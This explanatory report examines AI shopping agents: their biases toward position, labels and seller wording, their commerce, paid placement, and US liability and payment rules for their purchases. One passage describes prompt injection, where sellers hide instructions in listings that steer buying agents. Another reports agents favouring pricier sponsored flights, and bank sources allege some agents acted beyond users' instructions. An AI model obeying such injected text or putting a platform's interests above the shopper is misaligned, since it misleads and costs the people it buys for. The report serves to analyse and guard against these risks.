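For a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time, the chance changed like this:

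| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models favoured cheaper, better-rated products with more reviews, as a sensible shopper would. But the shop's own endorsement, which the researchers had assigned at random, also had a very large effect on their choices.

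Position mattered just as much for some models. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one product 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could have roughly doubled its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could have raised the price by about 17%.

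So a sponsored slot can increase a product's share even though the label makes agents less likely to choose it. If the product in the corner paid for that top-row place, its share would rise from 4.5% to about 20%, compared with about 22% without the label.

Position still matters when agents use a direct connection instead of a web page. In an experiment that gave agents a plain ranked list of product data, products near the top had an advantage, and telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

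### Two identical kettles

A small preference for one position matters more when many people use the same agent. Suppose a shop sells two identical $40 kettles, A and B, always lists A first, and has 10,000 customers who each buy one through an agent:

| Agents the customers use | Sales of A | Sales of B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference for position | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| All use an agent that picks the first kettle 65% of the time | 6,500 | 3,500 |
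| Half use that agent, half use one that picks the second 65% of the time | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| All use the first agent after an update reverses its preference | 3,500 | 6,500 |

In the second row, A earns $120,000 more than B for reasons unrelated to the kettles. Different agents' preferences can cancel out, as in the third row, but a single agent's preference applies to all the customers who use it. After the update in the last row, A's maker would lose 46% of its sales even though the kettle, its price and the page stayed the same. Allouah and colleagues found that updating a model can change products' market shares drastically.

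The customers lose nothing at first, because the kettles are the same. But B's maker now has a good reason to pay for the first position, and may recover the cost by raising the price. If B were slightly better than A, customers would also get the worse kettle more often.

### Which findings hold for newer models?

Labels still seem to affect agents' choices. A poster on the same project by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It lists the same pattern, in which a sponsored label lowers a product's chances and the shop's endorsement raises them. The models also still favour products that are cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed.

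Position effects now vary a lot between models. In *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first option about half the time, as expected if order doesn't matter. Mistral-Nemo 12B picked it 80.7% of the time, and the Qwen3 models only about 20%. But in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), which tested how agents choose software tools, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini strongly favoured the first position and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the second. Low position bias in one model on one task is therefore weak evidence about related models or other tasks.

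*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents inspected more products than people do, and a low rank did less to reduce a product's chance of being inspected. They were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. Position affected their final choices mostly at low reasoning settings, so more reasoning helps.

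Li and colleagues found the same tendency. With all eight sales techniques in use, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in the general shop in 51.7% of runs at the low reasoning setting and 90.0% at the high one. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 50%. But extra reasoning costs the company that runs the agent money, and a customer may not know how much reasoning the agent does for an order of detergent.

### How much is a seller's claim worth?

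Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the value of sellers' claims in money. They gave a model a choice between two products matched on price, rating and specifications, with one sentence added to the description of one of them. Then they raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the measure of what the sentence is worth to the seller.

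For headphones, two of the models gave these results:

| Sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3% | 7.6% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | None |

On a $130 pair of headphones, the best-seller sentence would let the seller charge GPT-4o's user about $17 more.

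The model's response to the third sentence is the clearest evidence of poor judgement. The rival product's description stated the same fact in different words, "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", so the model was paying for the wording alone. The first two sentences contain information that a careful buyer might reasonably pay something for.

GPT-4o is an old model, and the results differ too much between models to predict how a current one would behave. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet usually picked the product that experts recommended, but it switched as soon as that product cost slightly more, so its low figures don't mean that it ignored the claims.

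Other experiments also show that short texts can sway agents. According to Buecheler and colleagues' summary of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied prices, ratings, product order and persuasive text, and found large, predictable shifts in agents' choices.

Sellers can also use AI to write product descriptions that appeal to buying agents. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description for this purpose, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but a few had a large one. A new description for an iPhone cover raised its share by 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rewriting costs little, so a seller can try many versions and keep the ones that work.

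### False claims and hidden instructions

Honest sellers may get too little credit for evidence. In *Advertising to Agents*, the models chose a tool with a sales-heavy description over its rival in 68% to 95% of cases. Adding made-up statistics and endorsements to the praise lowered the seller's result by only 2 points. Lying didn't help in that test, but the models also gave no extra weight to claims that someone could check. This matters for companies whose agents buy on AWS Marketplace, where vendors write their own descriptions.

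A "Sponsored" label reduced the effect of the sales text by 26 to 29 points in the three models tested with it. A general warning in the agent's instructions reduced it much less, and had no effect on GPT-5.4-mini.

A dishonest seller can put instructions for the agent in a listing, perhaps where people won't see them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives both the customer's request and the seller's page as text, and may fail to keep the two apart. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier research in which such text made AI search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended all the products less often, so the sellers as a group gained nothing.

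A spending limit doesn't stop a tricked agent from buying the wrong $30 product. To prevent that, the shop has to police its listings, and the agent should take facts such as sales figures from the shop's records, not the seller's description.

### When the seller has an agent too

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent to each of its invented customers and businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses and asked them questions, for example whether a restaurant had free parking. The businesses' agents answered and sent proposals, and the customer's agent accepted one and paid.

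The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when the search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did.

This resembles the kettle problem, except that the agents favor a proposal for arriving early rather than for its position. If customers' agents keep behaving this way, a restaurant would gain more by replying faster than by improving its food. A customer's agent could avoid the problem by waiting for several proposals before comparing them. The models tested are now more than a year old, and it is unclear whether newer ones have the same weakness.

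Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested a similar market with real goods. Agents posted items, made offers and closed deals in the company's Slack channel without further approval from their owners. Using real goods makes the test more realistic, but a Slack channel has little in common with a retailer's search page.

### From mock shops to Sparky and Alexa for Shopping

The retailers' own agents could do better or worse than the agents in these tests. Sparky can draw on a household's past purchases, so it may not have to compare 70 products to choose a detergent. Both agents can also use their retailer's product data, which should help with facts that a web page shows late. But a retailer has less reason to build an agent that resists its own sales techniques.

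Results for a single model can't be applied directly to these shopping agents either. Buecheler and colleagues tested Nova Micro, a small model from the same family as the Nova models used in Amazon's Rufus. It recommended the more expensive of two identical products in 44% of trials when the prices differed by 10%. That would be alarming in a shopping agent, but Amazon may use larger Nova models in Rufus, and it combines them with other models.

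### Paid placement in the retailers' agents

Both retailers show advertising in their agents. Sparky's sponsored prompts are suggested questions connected to an advertiser's product. A customer who taps one starts a conversation the advertiser has paid for. Alexa for Shopping includes sponsored products among its recommendations.

It is less clear whether payment affects what the agent puts in a cart. As Rijo points out, Walmart didn't say in its 30 October post whether any of Sparky's picks are paid. In the post's stained-sweater example, the products appear under the heading "Sparky's Picks", which could equally cover paid products, although it sounds like an independent recommendation.

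On a page of search results, a customer can see that a product is labeled "Sponsored" and scroll past it to others. A cart built from a photographed list shows only one product for each item, so the customer sees no alternatives. If the $16.99 plates in Walmart's example were a paid placement, a label in the cart would be the customer's only sign that another pack might have suited them better.

The retailers can make a reasonable case for advertising, which helps pay for their free assistants and gives new products a chance. In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, doubling the number of reviews was worth between 17% and 37% of a product's price. Without advertising, an agent might therefore keep buying established brands, making it hard for a good new detergent with only 12 reviews to get more. A relevant ad may also lead customers to a product they like.

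Critics doubt that agents will put the customer first. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes a study by Princeton and the University of Washington in which 23 models helped users book flights while the platform had an interest in sponsored flights. Fifteen of the 23 models favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in more than half of cases.

The flight study seems to contradict the finding that a "Sponsored" label makes agents less likely to choose a product. The results probably differ because of whom the agents work for. An agent that acts only for the shopper can treat the label as a reason for caution, but the agents in the flight study also had the platform's interests to consider. If so, Sparky and Alexa for Shopping are more like the agents in the flight study, and Meta's Muse would be too if it had to show Amazon's ads.

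Bartholomew (2026), a law professor at the University at Buffalo, argues in *What we lose when AI does our shopping* that without new legal protections, automated shopping could erode the economic, psychological and social benefits people get from shopping on their own terms.

In an experiment for *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues had people choose an eBook using either an AI assistant or an ordinary search page. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which summarises the results for 2,012 participants, reports that people chose sponsored books much more often when the assistant actively promoted them than when the search page only displayed them.

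But participants also chose between the book and $1, and their choices didn't differ significantly between the groups. The sponsored books may have been about as good as the others, or the $1 test may be too crude to detect slight disappointment. A poor choice would cost the buyer more with a $900 laptop than with an eBook.

### Does it help if the shopper decides?

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that an agent that recommends two products and lets the customer choose can leave the customer worse off than one that chooses alone, even when the agent ranks every product correctly. The argument relies on the observation that people pay too much attention to whichever difference stands out, price or quality.

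In this invented example, a shop sells a good coffee maker for $60 and a basic one for $30. One customer values the good one at $100 and the basic one at $40. The good one costs twice as much but is worth two and a half times as much, so its quality stands out. The customer buys it and is $40 better off.

Now an AI assistant adds a middling machine from another shop, worth $78 to this customer and priced at $40. Competition lowers the good machine's price to $55. The assistant correctly recommends these two, with the good one first, since it would leave the customer $45 better off. But the good machine now costs 38% more than its rival and is worth only 28% more, so its price stands out. If that leads the customer to buy the middling machine, they are $38 better off, which is $2 less than before the assistant existed.

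The effect depends on the products, and in the model customers as a whole can still gain from the assistant. An agent that chose for this customer would have picked the good machine. In the model, though, the agent knows exactly what each product is worth to the customer, and the agents in the experiments often got much simpler things wrong.

### Making agents choose better

Li and colleagues reduced the errors with a program that structures the agent's work. Before the agent opens the shop, it writes down the requirements, the preferences and any priorities the customer stated, and this record stays fixed. Before it buys, it can call a checking tool that prompts it to show, with evidence from the shop, that it has searched enough and that no missing fact could change the result.

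With this program, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 80% of runs in the shop with 88 pages of results, up from 0% without it. Giving the agent similar advice in ordinary instructions raised the figure to only 13.3%. The checking tool accounted for most of the gain. In the general shop, the program made the smaller GPT-5.6-Terra take 2.6 times as long. The extra time is minor when buying a laptop but may not be worthwhile for paper plates.

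Customers can't add such a program to Sparky, but they can state their priorities. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to put price first, the agents became much more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the shop's endorsement. A badge or sales pitch therefore has less influence on an agent asked for "the cheapest unscented detergent per wash, including delivery" than on one asked for "a good detergent".

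## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

In the United States, the customer is usually responsible for an order that their agent places, even one they didn't want. If the shop takes the goods back, the customer loses only time. The bank or the shop normally bears the loss when a thief places the order. Cases where an agent goes beyond its instructions are the hardest, because no US court appears to have decided when the company behind the agent has to pay.

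### One order, four failures

Suppose a parent asks an agent for winter boots in size 3, and the agent spends $90 on a pair. The order could go wrong in four ways:

| Failure | What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the request | It buys a baby's size 3, but the child is eight | The parent, unless the shop takes the boots back |
| The agent exceeds its permission | It should have asked before spending more than $50 | The parent at first, with a possible claim against the agent's maker or the shop |
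| A seller deceives the agent | The "waterproof" boots leak | The seller, if the parent disputes the order |
| A thief uses the agent | The boots go to a stranger's address | The shop or the bank |

### When does an agent's order bind the customer?

Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law on electronic contracts, and New York has a similar law. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. These programs can form a contract even if nobody has read the terms. The parent therefore can't cancel the order just because software placed it.

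Under the Act's official commentary, an electronic agent is a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters recognized that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. Treating an agent as only a tool helped Perplexity against Amazon, but it works against a customer whose agent buys the wrong thing.

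An exception lets someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent undo the transaction if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report it promptly and follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and they must not have used them. A parent who typed 10 pairs instead of one at an automated checkout might qualify, but most shops show the total before payment, which gives the customer a chance to correct the mistake. The exception covers errors that a person makes, so it probably doesn't help when the parent's own agent misreads the size.

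A retailer would also struggle to deny responsibility for its own agent. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) notes that Air Canada once argued that its chatbot had acted independently, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. That decision doesn't bind US courts, but if a shop's assistant told the parent that the boots were waterproof, the shop could hardly blame the assistant.

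### What counts as an unauthorised payment?

Banks have to refund most unauthorised payments, so who pays for an agent's mistake depends largely on what "unauthorised" means. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the definition differs between debit and credit cards.

Debit cards come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the federal rules that implement it. If a customer gives someone their card or login to make payments, the law presumes that the payments are authorised, even when that person does more than the customer intended. The presumption lasts until the customer tells the bank that the permission has ended. Goodwin applies the same rule to AI agents.

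Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), points out that Regulation E also requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers, which may give the parent an argument for a refund. But if the agent agreed to pay $90 and the shop charged $90, the bank would probably find nothing to correct.

Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which cover credit cards, a payment is authorised if whoever started it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the customer's own conduct gave others good reason to believe permission existed. A parent who has linked Muse to a Walmart account and set a spending limit has given Walmart good reason to believe that Muse is allowed to buy things.

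A customer who paid by credit card can also dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. This doesn't cover complaints about the quality of goods they have accepted, so the parent shouldn't let the child wear the boots before disputing the charge. A dispute is also little help if the boots are the wrong size, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

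Federal law gives debit card users no equivalent right, although the card networks' own rules often let them dispute such purchases. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent arranges a $300 purchase. The extra protection on credit cards is a good reason to want that choice.

Goodwin expects some customers to misuse it. A parent who dislikes the boots has an incentive to report a failed delivery. If the bank sides with the customer, it usually recovers the money from the shop through a chargeback, and a shop with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose its payment processor. Large retailers can use contracts to make the agent's maker accept this risk, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

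### The wrong size and the missed limit

Target has been unusually explicit about agents' mistakes. TechSpot reported that on 22 March Target changed its terms to cover a planned service in which Google's Gemini shops there for customers. Wilkins reports in *Target Warns That If Its AI Shopping Agent Makes an Expensive Mistake* that orders the agent places are "considered transactions authorized by you". Customers must review what the agent does and promptly report anything outside the permissions they gave.

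A Target spokesperson said customers could still try to return such purchases as usual. Walmart also applies its normal returns process. For the boots, the returns process matters more than the legal rules, because returning them doesn't require arguing about who made the mistake.

Returns work less well for fresh food, final-sale goods and large errors. *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (Stern and Greenwood, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. If an agent bought 100 pairs of the boots, the parent would have $9,000 on a card while waiting for the refund.

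Walmart tells customers in its terms of use to "review and verify" AI output before they buy anything, according to ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms. That is reasonable advice for a cart that Sparky has built, but customers can't follow it when an agent makes the purchase for them.

When a parent's shopping agent spends $90 despite a $50 limit, whom the parent can complain to depends on who was supposed to enforce the limit. If the parent set it in Walmart's Agent Profile, Walmart's system should have stopped the order, and the parent has a strong complaint against Walmart. If the parent only told Muse to ask before spending more than $50, Walmart may never have received the instruction. The parent's complaint is then against Meta, and the card rules probably still treat the payment as authorised.

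### Can the customer claim from the agent's maker?

Goodwin considers it fairly clear how risk is divided between customers and banks, but not how it is divided between customers and the companies that provide agents. Each case would depend on what the customer asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The provider's terms also matter, and consumer software terms commonly exclude or cap the company's liability for errors.

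Whether the provider is legally the customer's agent is an open question. A human agent, such as a buyer at an auction, must act loyally and carefully and can owe the client money for exceeding their authority. If the same duties applied to Meta, the parent could argue that Muse should have asked about the size. Companies will probably write their terms to avoid this role. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (October 2025) reported that courts had yet to apply the law of agency to autonomous AI systems. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling on Comet was about access to computers, not payment.

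Disputes can also arise over how much an agent should assume without being told. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that a usable connection was an obvious condition, and the provider could answer that the traveller never mentioned it. Requiring customers to approve every detail would prevent the dispute but remove most of the convenience of using an agent.

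Few people will go to court over $90, so the first rulings may well come from disputes over expensive trips or business purchases. New legislation may not settle who pays either. Cross reports that two US senators introduced a bill on 1 October to make developers and operators liable when their agents cause hacking damage, but it wouldn't obviously cover a mistaken purchase.

### A dishonest seller or a thief

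If the boots came from another seller on Walmart's marketplace, the parent may get less help from Walmart. According to ConductAtlas, Walmart's terms disclaim responsibility for marketplace sellers, their products and their claims as far as the law allows. But the parent can still reject boots that leak if the seller described them as waterproof, and can dispute the charge if they paid by credit card.

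The case is harder if the seller described the boots accurately but hid an instruction in the listing that made the agent choose them. The parent then has the boots the listing promised and may never find out why the agent picked them. A return is probably the only practical remedy.

Customers have much better protection against a thief, because they never gave the thief permission. Federal law limits a credit card holder's loss to $50. The limit for a lost or stolen debit card is also $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days of discovering the loss, according to *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook. After that it can rise to $500, and a customer who ignores a statement for more than 60 days can lose more.

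In practice, the parent would probably pay nothing, because the card networks promise customers "zero liability" under certain conditions. The bank refunds the $90 and may recover it from the shop, unless the shop can show that the customer authorised the order.

It isn't always clear whether a misled agent or a thief made a payment. Suppose a criminal plants text on a web page that makes the agent send the boots to the criminal's address. The bank could argue that the parent had authorised the agent to pay, while the parent could argue that the criminal had started the payment. If the parent used a debit card, they could lose the full $90 if the bank's argument succeeds, but no more than $50 if theirs does and they reported the loss promptly. No US court appears to have ruled on this question.

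### How can a shop prove what the customer approved?

Shops have always had to answer claims that a customer didn't authorise a payment, but their evidence usually concerns a person at a checkout. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that merchants will probably use their existing fraud checks to block agents' purchases unless there is an accepted way to prove that the customer authorised them.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in 2025, records permission in digitally signed documents called mandates. A digital signature shows who approved a document and whether anyone has changed it since. For the boots, the process would work roughly like this:

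1. The parent tells the agent what to buy and sets conditions, such as a maximum price of $100 and the right to return the boots.
2. An Intent Mandate records those instructions.
3. The agent finds a pair and puts together a cart with the exact product, size and price.
4. A Cart Mandate records that purchase. Either the parent approves the cart, or the agent completes the order because it falls within the Intent Mandate.
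5. If there is a dispute, the shop and the bank can compare the two mandates.

If the Intent Mandate specifies a youth size 3 and the Cart Mandate lists a baby's size 3, the agent clearly made the mistake. If the Intent Mandate specifies only "size 3", it accurately records an ambiguous request. Even a perfect record doesn't establish who has to pay for the agent's mistake.

Card networks are also giving agents their own payment credentials. Mastercard's system replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number linked to one agent, the customer's account and the permission the customer gave. When the agent pays, the network can check that the token belongs to that agent, so a stolen token should not work in another program.

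Visa's framework gives agents credentials that banks can verify during a payment. Visa also requires companies that offer these agents to register, authenticate the customer's instruction, enforce the customer's limits and keep records. Goodwin notes that following these rules probably protects a company from Visa's fines but not from claims by its own customers.

Muse can buy at Walmart without a card number or token because Walmart charges the card already on file. Walmart's own records are therefore likely to be the main evidence of what the customer allowed. This is convenient, but it leaves that evidence with one party to the dispute. A mandate that the customer signed and kept would be easier for both sides to trust.

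### Why do banks block agents?

On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that major banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts, usually because customers had given the agents their logins. Most banks require customers to log in themselves. Among large US banks, Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting their access.

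Mills's unnamed sources also said that some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. This claim is less certain. Reuters could not immediately verify the reported detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank hadn't seen "rogue" agents on its platforms. Cross reports that the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks a double-digit number of login attempts by agents each week, very few for a company of its size.

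JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has said publicly that the bank won't let outside agents move money or pay bills from customers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Most banks allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent check a balance but not send a payment.

Banks have good reason to be careful even though the law often makes customers responsible for what their agents do. One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell whether a customer authorised an agent or the agent got in without permission. The bank may owe the customer a refund if the agent had no permission, but not if the customer authorised it.

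A ban on moving money from an account doesn't necessarily stop an agent from paying by card. JPMorgan also blocks agents that shop with a card number the customer has given them, but agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by PYMNTS. The block probably doesn't affect JPMorgan customers who buy from Walmart through Muse, because Muse never receives the card number.

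### Virtual cards with built-in limits

The payments processor FIS has proposed a narrower form of access, according to Cross. Each agent would get a virtual card (a card number without a physical card) with a spending limit, a list of approved merchants and an expiry date. Cross says FIS is the first major processor to advocate this publicly.

For the boots, the parent might create a card that works only at two shoe shops, allows $100 in total and expires on Sunday. The card would block an order for 100 pairs and be nearly useless to a thief who wanted a phone, but the agent could still buy the wrong size.

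Similar cards already exist. The payments company Stripe lets agents pay with single-use virtual cards, although merchants say these count as commercial cards and cost them more to accept. In July, Corpay launched a product for businesses that lets approved agents create virtual cards within their company's existing payment controls (Bacudo, 2026, *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments*). PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) reports that Ramp, Mercury and Sunrate also give agents company cards.

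### When the customer is a company

A company that gives its agent a budget has less legal protection than a consumer, because Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts. Goodwin explains that if a company and its bank agree on a reasonable security procedure for bank transfers, and the bank follows it in good faith, the company is generally responsible for the payment even if nobody authorised it.

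Credit cards protect companies somewhat better. The $50 limit on unauthorised use applies to business cards too, but a company with at least 10 employee cards from one bank can agree to accept more risk. The federal right to dispute a charge for goods that a shop didn't deliver as agreed excludes business purchases. If the agent charges software to the company's AWS bill, the company would normally have to ask the seller for a refund.

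A company's own approval rules don't necessarily bind the seller. Suppose a company approves a $2,400 renewal with a named supplier, and its agent buys an equivalent service elsewhere for $2,000. The purchase is within budget, but, as PYMNTS points out, the approval doesn't cover a different seller. The new seller received an order and a valid payment, and had no reason to suspect a problem. If the old contract then renews automatically, the company could end up paying $4,400 for two services when it needed one.

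Many companies check payments more carefully than this. PYMNTS reports that 57% of surveyed chief financial officers require two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments. Doing this for every $90 order would cancel out much of the time an agent saves. It would take less time to have the payment system check the seller's name as well as the amount, and send the order to a person only when the seller is new.
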